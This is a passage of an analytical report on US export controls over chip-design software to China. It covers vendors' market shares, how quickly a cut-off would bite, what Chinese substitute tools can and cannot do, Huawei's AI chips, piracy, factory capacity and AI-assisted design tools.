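Foundries strengthen the tie by developing process design kits with the vendors about two years before production starts, and by specifying which tools customers must use to check a layout before submitting it. In August 2026, for example, All About Circuits reported that Cadence had certified its tools for Intel's coming 18A-P and 14A processes. A Chinese brokerage report, *EDA：断供背景下国产替代曙光已现* (2025), claims that the kit for TSMC's 5-nanometre process works only with Synopsys and Cadence tools. That cannot be quite right,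 since TSMC also requires Calibre, but a Chinese vendor whose tools do not work with the kit has little to offer TSMC's customers.

Companies that have their chips made in China depend less on American design tools. SMIC, the country's leading foundry, can prepare its process design kits for Chinese tools, and being on the US Entity List gives it a strong reason to do so. Chinese companies that want to use TSMC depend most on the American tools, but the US can already restrict those companies through its rules on foundries.

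### The three vendors' share of the Chinese market

The most detailed recent figures, for 2024, come from *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起* (吴 and 胡, 2025), a report for the brokerage China Galaxy Securities. They show Synopsys with 32% of the Chinese market, Cadence with 29.1% and Siemens EDA with 16.6%, a total of 77.7%, or 82.5% including Ansys, which is now part of Synopsys. The largest Chinese supplier, Huada Empyrean, had 5.9%.

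Other estimates are similar. MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025) gives the three vendors more than 70%, and TrendForce's *Five-Year-Old Chinese EDA Firm Univista Sets Sights on IPO* (2025) cites a figure above 80%. About four-fifths is a reasonable summary for 2024. Their combined share may have declined since, because Synopsys's Chinese sales fell sharply in 2025, though Cadence's rose.

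### What a cut-off stops, and when

A cut-off immediately stops new purchases, downloads, updates, bug fixes and help from the vendor's engineers. It also stops deliveries of design IP, so a team that has not yet licensed the memory interface for its AI chip must design one itself, find another supplier or wait.

Customers would lose their keys more slowly. If contracts average two and a half years and expire at a steady rate, about 40% of customers would lose their keys in the first year. New process kits would also come out during that year, and customers would not have the updated tools to use them. A few very old copies may never expire, because vendors commonly sold permanent licences until the 2000s, but those copies are of little use for a modern AI chip.

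Much would continue as before if China were cut off from the software. Installed copies would run until their licence keys expired, older processes need few updates, and a foundry that already has the file for a finished design can keep making the chip for years. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a design at 7 nanometres or below takes 12 to 24 months, so in the first year China's factories would mostly make chips designed before the cut-off. The damage would appear later, when the next generation of chips arrived late or performed worse than planned. The 2025 restriction lasted about 40 days, which was far too short to test this.

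### Controls on chips, machines and software

The US also restricts China's access to finished AI chips and chipmaking machines. The three kinds of control take effect at different speeds.

| Control on | What it blocks | When it reduces supply | Main ways round it | After it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Purchases of computing power | At once | Smuggling, renting chips abroad | Sales can resume within months |
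| Chipmaking machines | New factories and finer processes | Over several years | Older machines, stockpiled parts | New production takes a year or more |
| Design software | New chip designs | After a year or more | False names, unlicensed copies, Chinese tools | Access returns within days |

Controls on finished chips have the quickest effect, but a buyer can hide a chip in ordinary freight or use one without importing it. The November 2026 rule addresses both problems. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk of diversion. The rule's threshold for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure for chips, according to Morrison Foerster. That equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, so smaller rentals remain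 possible.

Chipmaking machines are much harder to smuggle, because they are huge and need the maker's engineers to install and maintain them. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest details on chips, and since 2019 the Dutch government has kept it from shipping them to China. SMIC still reached 7 nanometres by multipatterning on older machines, but that method is slower and wastes more chips.

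Software is the easiest of the three to copy and the easiest for a vendor to disable remotely. Buyers can evade the control by using a false name, as NUDT did for five years. Governments can also reverse a software control quickly, which makes it convenient in trade talks, but they have used chip controls in the same way. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government would grant licences for its H20 chip, three months after restricting it.

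### What Chinese designers did in 2025 and afterwards

BIS gave so little guidance with its May 2025 letters that the vendors at first stopped all their activities in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House lifts chip design export ban on China*. Chinese suppliers saw an opportunity, and by 4 June the Shanghai company UniVista was offering free trials of its main tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s UniVista Reportedly Offers Free EDA Trials as U.S. Tightens Curbs* (2025). But a free trial requires little commitment from a designer, so the offer does not show that anyone moved a live project to new software.

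On 9 June, DIGITIMES reported that some Chinese companies had quietly regained access to chip-design software after a phone call between Trump and Xi, more than three weeks before BIS formally withdrew the letters. *Chinese Chipmakers See Relief as US Lifts EDA Tool Curbs* (Ning, 2025) notes that the withdrawal did not help companies on the Entity List.

The Chinese government could also put pressure on a vendor. Its competition regulator delayed approval of Synopsys's $35 billion purchase of Ansys. Wang's *China delays Synopsys–Ansys deal amid heightened US tech export curbs* linked the delay to the software restriction.

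The change since then is clearest at Synopsys, whose revenue from China, excluding Ansys, fell 22% in the 2025 financial year. Its managers said companies it could not supply were "looking for alternatives", usually Chinese ones. Kundojjala and colleagues add that the local suppliers gained mainly in older processes. But Synopsys's decline began before the May letters, and Cadence had no such fall, so Chinese designers do not seem to have abandoned American tools in general. Companies under restrictions had to look elsewhere, and some others probably began testing a second supplier in case the US cut them off again.

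### What Chinese suppliers can and cannot do

吴 and 胡 reproduce estimates of how much of each kind of work a mature Chinese product can handle.

| Type of tool | Coverage | Process generations supported |
|---|---|---|
| Analog, memory, radio and display design | 100% | Mostly 14 nm, some at 7 or 5 nm |
| Digital design | 80% | Mostly 14 nm, some at 7 nm |
| Chip manufacturing | 70% | Mostly 14 nm, some at 5 to 7 nm |
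| Packaging | 60% | Not stated |

These figures are probably generous. They come from an article by Empyrean's chairman, Liu Weiping, and colleagues, and the brokerage that reprinted them recommends Empyrean's shares. Coverage also measures whether a tool exists, not whether it produces a fast chip. The 80% figure matters most because the arithmetic circuits of an AI chip are digital. A designer still needs a foreign tool for each step that domestic tools don't cover.

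Following the design process from start to finish gives a more specific picture:

- **Simulation and emulation.** UniVista is the only Chinese vendor that covers the whole process of checking a digital design, according to TrendForce. It and a rival, X-Epic, also sell emulators.
- **Synthesis.** 吴 and 胡 count this among the steps where some Chinese tools can compete with foreign ones, along with formal verification.
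- **Placement and routing.** This step is missing from their list of strengths. Giga Design Automation, which has money from China's state chip fund, is one of the companies working on it.
- **Final checks.** Some Chinese tools can compete in checking layouts, but foreign foundries still require Calibre.
- **Design IP.** In June 2025 UniVista announced a working test chip for connecting a processor to HBM3, the stacked high-speed memory that AI chips use.

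Empyrean is strongest outside digital logic. It offers a complete set of tools for analog chips, and in August 2025 it reportedly launched one for memory chips, according to TrendForce's *Empyrean Reportedly Unveils China’s First Full-Process EDA Platform for Memory Chip Production* (2025). A chip company can fill the gaps with tools from several suppliers, but Chinese vendors use different data formats, so their tools often do not work together. Foreign tools still have about 90% of the Chinese market below 5 nanometres.

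The industry is also small and fragmented. China has more than 100 EDA companies, but fewer than ten have annual revenue above 100 million yuan (about $14 million). The industry employs around 8,000 people, far fewer than Cadence alone. DIGITIMES reported in April 2026 that Empyrean's profit was falling despite demand for local tools.

Packaging may become the most important gap. In May 2026 DIGITIMES reported that a Huawei proposal called the "Tau Law" was shifting the Chinese industry's focus from printing finer features to stacking chips and joining them in one package. Stacking and joining chips could get more computing power out of older factories. But packaging has the lowest coverage in the table, and the US has controlled some of the software for it since December 2024.

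### Which tools Chinese AI chips used

Companies rarely disclose which design tools they used for a particular chip. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, named Cadence and Synopsys as suppliers of EDA tools and design IP in its 2020 share prospectus. The evidence for Huawei's first large AI chip, the Ascend 910, is indirect. TSMC made it on a 7-nanometre process in 2019, the year Synopsys claimed to have 100% of the market at 12 nanometres and below. If that claim was even roughly true, Huawei used Synopsys tools for at least part of the design work.

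Huawei's later chips are the best available evidence of how a long cut-off from US design software affects a chip designer. Huawei has been on the Entity List since May 2019 but still brought out new AI chips, which SMIC made at 7 nanometres. In 2023 Huawei announced that it and Chinese partners had developed design tools for 14 nanometres and above, but those tools alone would not have been enough for the 7-nanometre chips.

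Ryan Fedasiuk, a former China adviser at the US State Department, said in July 2025 that Huawei still relied on foreign EDA software for its upcoming processors, Tom's Hardware reported. Huawei may have kept older copies running, obtained software through others, or developed its own tools further than it announced. Six years on the Entity List did not stop Huawei from designing AI chips, though the listing may have slowed the work or made the chips worse.

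### Lost sales, Chinese substitutes and unlicensed copies

Critics of EDA controls argue that lost sales would leave American vendors with less to spend on research. The loss would be significant but bearable. Cadence spends about 30% of its revenue on research, or roughly $1.6 billion a year. If it lost all $680 million of its Chinese sales and cut research in proportion, it would spend about $200 million less a year. Its total revenue grew by almost $680 million in 2025. The effect on profit would be worse, because an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make. Some of the lost revenue would also pay for research at Chinese rivals.

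China's history with EDA software gives some support to the worry that bans speed up substitutes, and suggests that open sales can slow them just as much. China began developing its own EDA software in 1978, when a Western embargo kept it from buying the latest foreign tools, and in 1993 it completed a system of 28 tools called Panda. 吴 and 胡 write that China was then about five years behind the leaders. After the embargo ended in 1994, Cadence and Synopsys arrived with cheap or free software, and Chinese development stalled for about fifteen years.

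Panda also took years of work by about 200 specialists, and modern tools are far more complex. Even an established vendor, Mentor Graphics (now Siemens EDA), finished years late and lost its market lead when it tried to rewrite its whole range of software around 1990. A lasting ban might therefore hold China back for several years before substitutes caught up. A 40-day ban gives customers the same warning to find another supplier but denies them little in the meantime. The Wire China concluded that the 2025 restriction had benefited Chinese developers.

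**Unlicensed copies** weaken any control on software. Someone who defeats the key check can run a program indefinitely, and nobody knows how many such copies exist in China. But their users get no updates or support, which makes them risky for designing advanced chips. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a failed first version of such a chip costs $50 million to $100 million and causes a delay of 6 to 12 months. Emulators are also hardware, so they can't be copied by downloading. Piracy probably helps most with older processes, where Chinese tools are already strongest.

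### Manufacture as the tighter limit

The most serious objection is that China's supply of AI chips is limited mainly by its factories, not by design software. Once a company has completed a design, its supply depends on how many chips can be manufactured. In June 2025, while the EDA restriction was in force, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei already had designs ready for production, so better software would have done little to raise that number. SMIC's limited capacity at 7 nanometres and a shortage of high-speed memory were more immediate problems.

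Design software still affects how many chips China gets from each factory. A better layout can fit the same processor into less space, so a foundry gets more chips from each silicon wafer. Factories also need EDA software, for example to correct the patterns on masks for distortions in printing, a speciality of Siemens. Cutting off software could therefore slow some manufacturing.

Software controls could matter more if Chinese foundries moved to 5 or 3 nanometres in large volumes, because designers would need tools for those processes, where Chinese products are weakest. For now, a software cut-off would mainly delay the next generations of Chinese AI chips or make them less efficient. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory do more to limit how many AI chips China can make.

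### AI-assisted design

AI could reduce China's dependence on American chip-design software by helping Chinese companies write their own tools, or increase it by making the American tools more useful. On 30 September 2026 Synopsys (2026) and OpenAI announced GPT-Synopsys, an AI model for chip design. Soon afterwards, Synopsys's chief product management officer, Ravi Subramanian, told Nikkei Asia that the company was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI laboratories to offer similar tools in China, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026). Synopsys probably wants a local partner because OpenAI does not offer its services in China.

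Such a partnership would speed up Chinese chip design without making it independent. The Chinese model would supply the AI, but the design would still run through Synopsys's software and need its licence keys. The partnership could also increase the number of licences a customer needs, because AI agents try many more versions of a design than engineers do. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that AI features can raise a project's use of licensed capacity three- to fivefold. The 2024 licence rule for advanced chips made in China would also still apply.

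UniVista is trying to do without the American software altogether. According to TrendForce, its DesignAssistant is the first Chinese product to combine a large AI model with its maker's own design tools. It reduces China's dependence only for chips that those tools can handle, and most Chinese digital tools still can't handle processes more advanced than 14 nanometres.
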